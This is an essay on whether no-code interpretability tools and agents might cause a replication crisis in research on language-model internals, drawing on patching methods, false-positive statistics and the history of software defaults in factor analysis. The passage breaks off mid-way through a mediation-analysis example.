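# Will no-code interpretability tools cause a replication crisis in research on model internals?

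## What the tools do, and what a replication crisis would mean here

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and examines the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word. For most of the field's short history, researchers had to write code to read or change those numbers. A growing set of no-code tools, most of them web pages, now lets people do this by clicking, dragging or choosing from menus, and AI agents can do it from a request in plain English.

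Psychology had a replication crisis in the 2010s, when many published results could not be reproduced when other laboratories repeated the studies. Easy-to-use statistics software is one suspected cause. Whether research on model internals faces a similar crisis depends first on what its methods can establish.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta, uses four tokens for the word "Colosseum". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, based partly on the vectors of other tokens, but only those earlier in the text.

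The whole computation forms a grid, with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Each cell holds one vector, called an activation. The activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ is written $h_{\ell,i}$. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers, so a prompt of eleven tokens fills the grid with about seven million numbers.

A last step turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token, such as "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" or "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of".

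### Probing, patching and steering

Suppose a researcher suspects that by layer 20 the activation at the last token of a landmark's name already contains the landmark's country. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, can test this, though not on one prompt. The researcher gathers a few hundred sentences about French and Italian landmarks, records the activation $h$ at that spot in each, and fits

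$$P(\text{France}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as the activation, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the formula classifies the training sentences correctly. Its accuracy on new sentences measures how readable the property is. High accuracy shows that information about the country is present at that point, but the model's later layers may not use it.

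The same gap affects the logit lens, a relative of the probe that needs no training. It applies the model's own final decoding step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the top-scoring words. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of course material on interpretability, has students look at a well-known example in which a model translates from French to Chinese and its middle layers decode to English words. The model may be working through English, but the course page also raises two other possibilities that would produce the same output: the decoding matrix may lean towards English because it learned mostly from English text, or the English words may be by-products with no role in the translation.

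Activation patching goes further, because it interferes with the model. It replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the software stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position the software overwrites the activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run.

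The usual yardstick is the logit difference, $D = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, which is positive when "Paris" leads. Researchers often rescale it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference for Paris. For example, if $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

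Lincroft and colleagues carried out this swap at layer 20. They copied the activation at "Tower" in one prompt, which they call the source, onto "um", the last fragment of "Colosseum", in the other, which they call the target. The model's answer changed from Rome to Paris, so the activation at that position was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues stress that the result does not establish that the information sits only there, or that the same position matters for another pair. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across many layers, positions and prompt pairs before they draw a general conclusion. A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret, because a badly matched pair of prompts can also produce no change.

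A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

For the running example, $v$ could be the average activation on sentences about French landmarks minus the average on sentences about Italian ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push along $v$. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, the push is enough to change the answer. But the model may never use that direction without the push, or $v$ may carry several concepts at once. The recipe also has more settings than the formula suggests. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes InterpKit, a small program that runs the recipe with one command. The example command has to specify a pair of contrasting words ("aquatic" and "earth"), a layer (8) and a scale (2).

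### What a person can do without code at the end of 2026

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that hosts large open models for researchers, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes the standard way to use it, which is to write the experiment in Python and send it to the service. NDIF (2025) opened a public beta of a code-free alternative, Workbench, on 10 October 2025, and advertised it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion parameters. In the Northeastern course, students choose a model, type a prompt and decide which token position to examine, and Workbench supplies the decoding method and the heatmap. NDIF describes Workbench as an interface for exploratory analysis, which matters when someone later cites a screenshot from it as a finding.

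PatchLens, which its makers tried out on 61 people without an AI background, runs on the same service. To make a patch, the user picks a model from a menu, writes both prompts, and drags one cell of the grid onto another. The software allows a patch at only one position, always between matching layers, and it displays every cell through the plain logit lens. Early testers asked to patch several places at once, but Lincroft and colleagues refused, to keep the concept clear. PatchLens users therefore cannot run, in one go, the sweep that would support a general claim.

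InTraVisTo (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), a visualiser for people with no programming skill, also fills a grid with decoded words and lets the user overwrite an internal state with a token from the vocabulary. At every layer, PatchLens decodes with the matrix that produces the model's output, whereas InTraVisTo by default blends that matrix with the one that reads the input, in proportions that depend on depth. For many models, the two tools can therefore show different words for the same activation. InTraVisTo's users can switch decoders from a menu, but they may not know there is a reason to.

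Circuit tracing is the most heavily automated of the browser methods. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. Anthropic announced the release of the software in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), with an interface on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals. The user types a sentence and clicks "Generate Graph". An auxiliary network breaks the model's activations into features, which are directions meant to correspond to recognisable concepts. The software then calculates how strongly each feature feeds into later features and into the output, discards the weak links, and draws the rest as a graph. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs about two weeks after the launch.

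In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the method to change an answer given by the small model Gemma-2. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual value, both only in layers 16 to 21. The top answer became "Sacramento", with a probability of 0.30, compared with 0.44 for "Austin" before the change. The demonstration is persuasive, but it depends on two multipliers and a layer range that a person picked, and on that person's judgement of which features belong together under the label "Texas".

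Before a user makes any such judgement, the tool has already applied its default settings. The software explains only the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, lists a cap of 7,500 features, a threshold of 0.8 for keeping features and one of 0.98 for keeping links. Hanna and colleagues' code sample uses 0.95 for links, and the web addresses of their two example graphs contain pruning thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. None of these values is unreasonable, but someone who never opens the advanced settings sees one graph, with no indication of what another threshold would have added or removed.

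Neuronpedia also uses a language model to label the features. Lin concedes that the labels are often wrong. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne put the failure rate of Delphi, a separate labelling system, at 38%. Even with correct labels, the graphs often don't show why the model drew on one earlier token and not another. Hanna and colleagues explain that this is because the calculation takes the model's attention pattern as given.

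*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) is instead a tool for editing facts. It puts a graphical interface on a library of methods that rewrite a model's weights so that the model gives, for instance, Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. The user enters the fact, picks a method and can queue several edits. Switching to another model requires a setup step outside the interface. The Musk edit goes into layer 17, the library's default. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the layer where a fact matters most, would have selected layer 7, although Benz and colleagues got similar results there.

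Benz and colleagues also ran causal tracing on prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location. The method identified layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. They caution that they tested few cases, but conclude that the method may be unable to pin a fact to a single layer. A user who tried only one of these prompts would have seen one layer and not known that the result changes with the wording.

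With AI agents, users don't even need menus. Lin and colleagues write that getting started on research now takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They print a one-sentence request that tells a coding agent to replicate a named paper on a named model and submit the results, which the agent does within a ready-made framework. In *Mechanist*, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), the user describes a topic, and agents propose hypotheses and select the data, models, metrics and methods, choosing the methods from a library of 32. A separate agent checks whether a supported conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes, which is more than any of the browser tools attempts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent that probes activations for information about gender and finds suitable layers and token positions without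 human involvement. Researchers are still exploring such agents, which according to the survey do not yet gain clearly from current tools for reading model internals. The company Goodfire sells a comparable service, Silico, for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

An agent's choices also depend on defaults, which are set in written instructions that its user may never read. The instructions in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) give the agent's feature-finding component a default model, a default maximum of 500 prompts per category and a default layer of 0. Those in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) require the agent to run patching experiments after its first observations. That is sound advice, and it shows how one author's view of good method can shape every study the agent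 performs.

### Reproduce, replicate, generalise

A finding can "hold up" in three senses. It reproduces if the same code and data give the same numbers. It replicates if a new, independent run of the study leads to the same conclusion. It generalises if it holds for prompts, settings or models other than those studied.

Take the claim that a landmark's city is available at the last token of its name by layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B. Anyone who reruns the original prompts with the original software and gets the same result has reproduced the claim. A second team replicates it by reaching the same conclusion about that model with its own landmark prompts and code. The claim generalises if it also holds for the birthplaces of politicians, or in a Chinese model.

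Reproduction should be easier here than in psychology. It needs no human participants, and a model's weights stay the same, so the same prompt yields the same activations apart from rounding. But it does require a record of the settings. KnowledgeDebugger exports every parameter of a run along with its outcome. The file format that Neuronpedia publishes for circuit graphs also has a field for the settings, but the field is optional.

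Researchers in the field use "replication" and "generalisation" loosely. Benz and colleagues tried three new edits, found that the one with the features of known failures wrecked the model as predicted, and wrote that the published results "generalize to unseen cases". Testing three new cases of the same kind is a replication, and a very small one. Conversely, Lin and colleagues list as a "replication" a draft that tries Anthropic's work on emotion concepts on six open models. That draft tests generalisation, because the original claim about Anthropic's model could still be true if the test failed.

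### What would count as a crisis

A replication crisis in this field would mean that a large share of its published conclusions fail when independent teams rerun the studies, and that the failures go undetected for years. There is no agreed threshold for how large that share must be, but a failure rate of 50% would cast doubt on the whole literature, whereas 10% would be unsurprising in a young science.

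The delay in correcting errors matters as much as the share of conclusions that are wrong. Researchers normally overturn some striking claims within months, but if an error stands for five years, other papers, and perhaps safety decisions, will rest on it. The definition also covers only published conclusions, so even ten thousand students misreading a Workbench heatmap in class would not amount to a crisis unless some of their misreadings were published.

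Simple reruns can't detect non-identifiability, which is when several explanations fit the same evidence equally well. Any student who repeats the exercise will see the English words in the middle layers again, but that doesn't settle why they appear. A field could consistently reproduce its results and still be wrong about what they mean, so a rerun is a fair test of a conclusion only if it includes a measurement that would come out differently under the rival explanations.

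There are two separate questions here. The first is whether the field's evidence is already fragile, whoever collects it. The Eiffel Tower trace that moved between layers 12, 16 and 20 is an example of such fragility. The instability comes from the method, so a programmer who ran the same three sentences from a script would see it too. The second question is whether easy tools make matters worse. They could, for example by multiplying claims that rest on one prompt, or by settling choices that a programmer would have had to think about. They could also make matters better, because a sceptic can use the same interface to test a claim on more prompts. Even with strong evidence of fragility, answering the second question requires comparing people who use the tools with people who write code, or work published before the tools arrived with work published after.

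## The theory: how flexible analysis produces false findings

A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best one is more likely to report a fluke than the published statistics indicate. Statisticians knew this long before psychology's replication crisis. The size of the effect surprised many psychologists, as did the fact that it can arise even when someone runs a single analysis in good faith.

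A researcher running a significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. This figure is the p-value, and by convention a result counts as statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. If there is no real effect, the test therefore gives a false positive one time in 20. But that rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

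### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe two ways to break that condition. One is fishing, in which the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. The other is running a single test but choosing it after seeing the data, when different data would have led the researcher to choose a different test. They think honest researchers do the second all the time, and that it also produces extra false alarms.

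Suppose a study measures two unrelated outcomes, and the treatment affects neither. If one researcher tests both at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Another researcher plots the data, sees which outcome differs more between the groups, and tests only that one. This researcher can truthfully report running a single test, but the false-alarm rate is still 9.75%, because the larger difference is significant whenever either of them is.

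Gelman and Loken compare two papers that appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues reported that ovulation moved single women towards Barack Obama and married women towards Mitt Romney. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. These choices are all defensible, but the theory clearly didn't determine them, because two teams with very similar theories chose differently. Both teams found statistically significant results.

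Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but don't think this resolves the problem, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. For example, a result for pink alone or for red alone would have fitted the theory.

Patching has the same problem. A researcher who expects a model to "look up" a landmark's city might run a single sweep. If the strongest effect is at the landmark's name, the researcher can say the lookup happens there. If it is at the last word of the prompt, the researcher can say the model looks up the city just before it answers. Either result, and several others, could be taken to confirm the idea. PatchLens users also see the decoded words before they choose which cell to patch. The cell that Lincroft and colleagues drag in their demonstration had "France" as its top word and "Paris"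 as its third. Choosing cells this way is sensible for exploration, but nobody could attach a 5% false-alarm rate to the resulting patch.

### The size of the effect in simulations

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how often such freedom produces false positives. They simulated data with no real effect, mostly with 20 observations per condition, and analyzed it with the kinds of flexibility researchers commonly allow themselves. For each scenario, they drew 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one analysis reached significance.

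| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| One fixed test | 5% |
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first three liberties together | 30.9% |
| All four liberties | 60.7% |

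Checking the data more often raises the false positive rate above that of the second liberty. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests again after each new one and gives up at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues also used these liberties in a study of real students. They reported that people who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than people who had heard an instrumental track (p = 0.04). Every statement in the report was true, but it left out a third song, ten other questions, and that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also left out that the difference was not significant (p = 0.33) without an adjustment for the age of each student's father. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later wrote in *False-Positive Citations*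 that researchers had considered these practices about as wrong as jaywalking, until the simulations showed they were closer to bank robbery.

*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) extended the exercise to 12 practices. Choosing among ten unrelated outcomes produced a false-positive rate of about 40%. For most of the practices, increasing the sample from 30 to 300 per group did little or nothing to reduce false positives.

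### A patching menu with 24 settings

Suppose a patching tool has three menus. The first offers four ways to corrupt the prompt: another landmark, an unrelated word, random noise, or an average activation. The second offers three metrics: the logit difference, the probability of "Paris", or the change in the model's whole set of predictions. The third lets the user either copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to restore the answer, or copy a corrupted one into the clean run to break it. Together, the menus allow 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, all reasonable.

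Patching studies often report no p-value, so "false alarm" needs a definition. Suppose the user calls a component important if its average effect over a sample of prompts passes some bar, and that an irrelevant component passes this bar in 5% of samples. If the 24 settings gave independent results, the chance that an irrelevant component passes under at least one of them would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{24} \approx 0.71$$

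The true figure is probably lower, because the settings are correlated. They all use the same model and many of the same prompts, so an odd batch of prompts tends to produce false positives in several settings at once. If all 24 always agreed, the rate would still be 5%. In simulations, Stefan and Schönbrodt ran seven versions of the standard test for a difference between two groups on the same data. At least one version gave a false positive about 7.5% of the time, whereas seven independent tests would have done so 30% of the time.

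The false-positive rate for a patching menu can fall anywhere between 5% and 71%, depending on how closely its settings agree. The settings are unlikely to be near-copies, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that 73.2% of pairs of defensible settings led to different claims. If the 24 settings behaved like seven independent ones, the rate would be 30%.

The heatmap adds a second set of choices. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 12 tokens gives 384 cells. If none of them mattered, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 19. If ten cells matter and the test finds eight of them, it will flag about 27 cells in total, about 19 of them false positives.

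Correlation between cells changes how false positives are arranged, but not how many to expect. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a patch at layer 15 usually has much the same effect as one at layer 14. False positives therefore tend to form streaks, which look more like a mechanism than scattered dots would.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For one heatmap, this lowers the threshold for each cell to about 0.013%. For all 24 heatmaps, which contain 9,216 cells, the threshold falls to about 0.0005%. The correction only works if someone knows how many comparisons were made.

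### How many positive findings are true

A 5% false-alarm rate does not mean that 95% of positive findings are true. That share also depends on how many of the tested ideas were true to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for it, which in terms of probabilities is

$$\text{share true} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{prior}}{\text{power} \times \text{prior} + \alpha \times (1 - \text{prior})}$$

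The prior is the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true, the power is the chance that a study detects a true one, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a study wrongly confirms a false one. Suppose studies test 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 10%, a power of 80% and an $\alpha$ of 5%. They detect 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true.

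If flexible analysis raises the effective false-alarm rate to 30%, about what Simmons and colleagues found for three liberties combined, the false positives increase from 45 to 270, and only 80 of 350 findings (23%) are true. The published papers would still report a 5% threshold. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* also lists poorly validated new technology and software problems as possible causes of such a gap between the reported and effective rates.

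This calculation holds power constant, but as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out, a researcher who tries more analyses also detects more true effects. In its example, power might rise from 20% to 40% while the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. With a prior of 10%, the share of true findings would then stay at 31%. But the gain in power can offset the extra false alarms only in a field that starts with low power. When power is already 80%, even raising it to 100% would lift the share of true findings only from 23% to 27%. If interpretability's measurements are as good as its practitioners think, flexible analysis can do the field more harm than good.

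Ioannidis's wider conclusion, that most published findings are false, is disputed. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called the argument partly circular, because his model limits in advance how much evidence any study can provide. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model also treats every hypothesis as simply true or false. This assumption suits patching poorly, because swapping almost any activation changes the output a little, and the question is how much. The 64% and 23% therefore only show how sensitive the result is to the false-alarm rate. They are not estimates for interpretability, whose prior and power are unknown.

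### What an easy interface changes

The most obvious effect of no-code tools is that each attempt takes less time. Someone with time for three independent attempts has a 14% risk of at least one false alarm, compared with 71% for someone with time for 24. Stefan and Schönbrodt limited how much their simulated researchers searched, partly because they assumed that people don't automate the search with a script. AI agents make that assumption doubtful. Programmers could already try 24 settings with a few lines of code, but doing so usually leaves all 24 results in a file. Someone who clicks through the settings may be left with only the picture on the screen.

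That makes it hard to correct for the number of attempts. Simmons and colleagues rejected corrected thresholds because nobody can tell how many choices contributed to a finding. Software could count the attempts exactly, which a psychologist working from memory cannot do. But even a perfect log would miss some forking paths, because it would show only one test for the researcher who looked at two outcomes and tested the more promising one.

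The number of users matters too. Ioannidis has a version of the formula for several teams that study the same question. Suppose ten people each test the same idea once, properly, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, as before. If they publish only positive results, the chance that an idea with at least one positive result is true falls from 64% to 22%, even though the only thing anyone did wrong was leave a negative result unreported.

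If all ten publish, however, having many users helps, because a true idea would typically get eight positive results and a false one would usually get none or one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication raises the share of findings that are true, and the effect can be large. In the example above, a finding's chance of being true would rise from 23% to 83% if one independent study, with its settings chosen in advance, also came out positive. More users would therefore do the most damage in a field where only positive results are published.

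The fourth change concerns what people test. A specialist usually has some reason to suspect a particular layer or component. A newcomer can click on anything, and an agent can work through every feature in a list. If the prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true falls from 10% to 2%, the share of positive findings that are true falls from 64% to 25%, even if everyone runs a single honest test. The prior could also rise, because a linguist who can't program may well have better ideas about how a model handles grammar than the programmers do.

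Easy interfaces also help by taking choices away. Ioannidis expects more true findings in fields with standard methods than in fields where methods are still experimental and researchers report only the "best" results. In 2005, he gave artificial intelligence as an example of the second kind. A tool with one default setting reduces the 24 settings to one for everyone who keeps the default. But if the default is bad, all of those users make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

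### Does exact measurement protect the field?

Many interpretability researchers would object that psychology is the wrong comparison. Chris Olah, one of the field's early researchers, compared his work with brain science in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise, and colleagues elsewhere can study the same network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the field's observations "exactly precise" and its experiments "perfectly reproducible". Gelman and Loken concede that forking paths would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large, and measurement errors and variation were small.

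Much of this is right. Sampling noise is a real problem in interpretability, but researchers can largely remove it. A patch has an exact effect on one prompt, whereas most claims are about a whole class of prompts, and the effect varies across them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact effects for the connections inside GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. From one prompt to another, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. The uncertainty of an average over $n$ independently drawn prompts is then

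$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \times \text{mean}$$

The sampling error is 10% of the mean with 25 prompts and 1% with 2,500. An interpretability researcher needs only some computing time to get this improvement, whereas a psychologist would need 2,500 volunteers.

This also weakens the 71% calculation. If the bar for "important" is a fixed effect size, such as restoring a tenth of the clean run's preference for Paris, then an irrelevant component passes it less often as the number of prompts grows, and the false alarm rate falls towards zero under all 24 settings. The rate doesn't fall if the bar is statistical significance, because smaller effects become significant as the sample grows. With 100,000 prompts, a significant effect may be far too small to matter.

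The protection depends on people using the extra prompts. Someone who drags one cell in PatchLens has a sample of one. Testing a thousand landmarks in the sentence "X is in the city of" doesn't provide a thousand independent tests of how a model recalls locations, since they all share one wording, and the Eiffel Tower trace changed layers when the wording changed. Perfect repeatability can even mislead, because an interpretability researcher who reruns the same prompts will reproduce a fluke exactly, whereas a psychologist who repeats a study has to recruit new people, so a fluke will probably vanish.

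More prompts do nothing about real differences between settings. Write $\hat{\mu}_s$ for the average effect under setting $s$:

$$\hat{\mu}_s = \mu_s + \text{sampling noise}$$

As the number of prompts grows, the noise disappears and the result under each setting converges on its own value $\mu_s$, but these values can differ. A component might restore 60% of the logit difference but only 10% of the probability of "Paris", and using a million prompts would only make both figures more precise. The researcher still has to decide which figure answers the question, and can still choose the more impressive one.

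Ioannidis (2007), replying to critics of *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for what remains. Let $R$ be the ratio of true to false hypotheses, and let $u$ be the fraction of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive anyway. Even if the tests themselves made no errors at all, the share of true findings could not exceed

$$1 - \frac{u}{R + u}$$

A prior of 10% means that $R$ is 1/9. If $u$ is 0.26, which raises a 5% false-alarm rate to about 30%, then 24% of findings are true with ordinary data. Unlimited data would make measurement exact but raise that share only to 30%. We need evidence to know how large $u$ is in interpretability, and it could be small if researchers report every setting they try.

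Non-identifiability is an even harder problem, because the choice of setting may not be the cause. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and then that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

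The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list every possible circuit in it. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and each had several valid readings of what its neurons computed. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for each inside the network. Both fitted perfectly, each in more than one place. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. In their 2026 paper, they describe non-identifiability as a problem that persists "even with infinite samples".

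It is unclear whether large language models have this problem as badly as toy networks do, because nobody can list all of their circuits. The problem may also not matter to some users. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let someone control it, so two circuits that do this equally well are both acceptable. But researchers who claim that the model computes its answer by one particular route have to rule out the others.

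## Surveys of published research: what menus and defaults did in statistics

Statistics got no-code tools decades before interpretability did. Analyses that had once taken programming skill, or weeks of calculation by hand, became menu items that anyone with a dataset could run. Researchers have since surveyed published papers to see how people used them. Some of those papers contain the same mistake because they relied on the same software. Others look sound individually, but there are so many that readers struggle to tell real findings from chance results.

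### Factor analysis and its three defaults

Suppose 100 people answer a questionnaire with 20 questions, and a psychologist suspects that the answers reflect a few underlying traits, such as anxiety and sociability. The psychologist can use factor analysis to look for those traits in the correlations between answers, because questions whose answers rise and fall together probably have a common cause, called a factor. The psychologist has to decide how to extract the factors, how many to keep and how to rotate them. Rotating the factors re-expresses the solution so that each question belongs mainly to one factor.

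Kellow (2005), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Two Measurement Journals*, describes how SPSS and SAS, the packages psychologists used most, had defaults for all three decisions. Both packages extracted principal components, kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and applied a varimax rotation. Methodologists object to each of these defaults.

Principal components compress all the variation in the answers, including the random error in each one. A true factor model separates the variation that the questions share from the variation specific to each one. Components are therefore suitable for summarizing the data briefly, but not for naming the traits behind it.

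An eigenvalue measures how much variation a component accounts for, and 1 is the amount in a single question. The default rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. But the eigenvalues of 20 questions always add up to 20, so they average 1, and unless they are all equal, at least one must be above 1. If 100 people answered the 20 questions at random, eight or nine components would typically pass. Parallel analysis, an alternative from the 1960s, runs the same calculation on random numbers and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones. This random control was available for decades while the default stayed in use. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, conclude that the eigenvalue rule has little justification.

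Varimax rotation forces the factors to be uncorrelated, although traits such as anxiety and depression are usually correlated. Other rotations allow correlation and produce nearly the same result as varimax when the factors are uncorrelated, so a researcher loses almost nothing by using them.

Preacher and MacCallum show the damage with an example that J. Scott Armstrong published in 1967. A fictional analyst, Tom Swift, takes 11 measurements of each of 63 metal boxes. All 11 measurements depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift uses the three settings that later became the defaults and gets three components, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. They account for 90.7% of the variation, so the analysis is a success by the usual standard.

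Armstrong blamed factor analysis itself, whereas Preacher and MacCallum mostly blame the settings. For example, they estimate that the thickness and width of the boxes had a correlation of 0.60, which varimax cannot represent. They concede that Armstrong's data would have caused problems for any version of the method, because volume is a product of the dimensions and factor analysis assumes that measurements are sums of factors. They also accept that the three settings can work well together when the measurements contain little error and the factors are unrelated, but a researcher can't know in advance whether these conditions hold.

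Kellow counted how often researchers used the defaults in 212 analyses, which two psychological measurement journals published between January 1998 and October 2003.

| Decision | Default | Share using it | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to extract factors | Principal components | 64% | Principal axis factoring (27%) |
| How many to keep | Eigenvalue above 1 | Over 45% | Scree test, which looks for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues (42%) |
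| How to rotate | Varimax | 47% | Oblimin, which allows correlated factors (38%) |

The default was the most popular option each time, which Kellow calls "hegemony by default". But a count of choices can't show that the default caused them. Armstrong's fictional analyst used the same three settings in 1967, a year before SPSS first appeared, so SPSS's programmers may have built in what people already did.

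The packages had no default for a fourth decision, how strongly a question must relate to a factor before the researcher counts it as belonging there. Researchers still converged, most often on cut-offs of 0.3 (27%) and 0.4 (24%). Kellow traces both to textbooks, so conventions can evidently spread without help from software.

Not everyone accepted the packages' defaults. At most about 45% of the analyses used all three, and the true share may be much lower. About 41% of authors tried several rules for choosing the number of factors, and 18% tried both varimax and oblimin rotations. Trying both rotations is a useful check, but it becomes a forking path if the author reports only the nicer result.

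The best evidence that the software mattered is which alternatives researchers chose. Those who combined rules for the number of factors mostly combined the eigenvalue rule with the scree test, probably, Kellow suggests, because common packages offered both. Only about 8% used parallel analysis, which took extra work. This fits the idea that people choose from the options that are easy to use. A proper test would compare users before and after a package changed its default, or users of packages with different defaults. Kellow did neither, and the count stops in 2003, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. Preacher and MacCallum were not hopeful. Methodologists had repeatedly published warnings about these settings, with little apparent effect on practice.

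Even when researchers choose a better method from the menu, their results can depend on the software. Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, compared one well-regarded procedure, principal axis factoring with promax rotation, in SPSS and in a popular package for the programming language R. Both programs use the same name for the procedure, but there are three differences in how they extract factors and two in how they rotate them. On 247 real datasets, the results ranged from nearly identical to very different. In 42% of the datasets, the two programs assigned at least one question to different factors. Grieder discovered the problem only because a reviewer of an earlier paper suggested checking the results in a second program.

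R users write code, so programming was no protection. A paper that names its method but not its software may not contain enough information for anyone to repeat the analysis. The same goes for a screenshot of decoded words from PatchLens or InTraVisTo, because the two tools decode the same activation differently by default.

### Mediation analysis from a template

Researchers use mediation analysis to make claims about causes, which are bolder than the claims they make with factor analysis. Suppose students who take a coaching course get better exam marks, and a psychologist thinks the course works by raising their confidence. Confidence is the mediator. Researchers usually estimate the effect $a$ of the course on confidence and the effect $b$ of confidence on marks among students with the same coaching, then multiply the two. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, the part of the benefit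 supposedly due to the change in confidence.

PROCESS, Andrew Hayes's free add-on for SPSS and other packages, made it possible to run this analysis with a few clicks. The user picks a numbered template, which corresponds to a diagram of boxes and arrows, and assigns variables to the boxes. Psychologists adopted it widely.

The software will calculate $ab$ for any three columns of numbers. The result describes a cause only if nothing else affects both confidence and marks. Assigning students to the course at random doesn't guarantee this, because nobody assigned their confidence. Suppose that ability $U$ raises both, and that neither the course $X$ nor confidence $M$ has any effect at all on marks $Y$:

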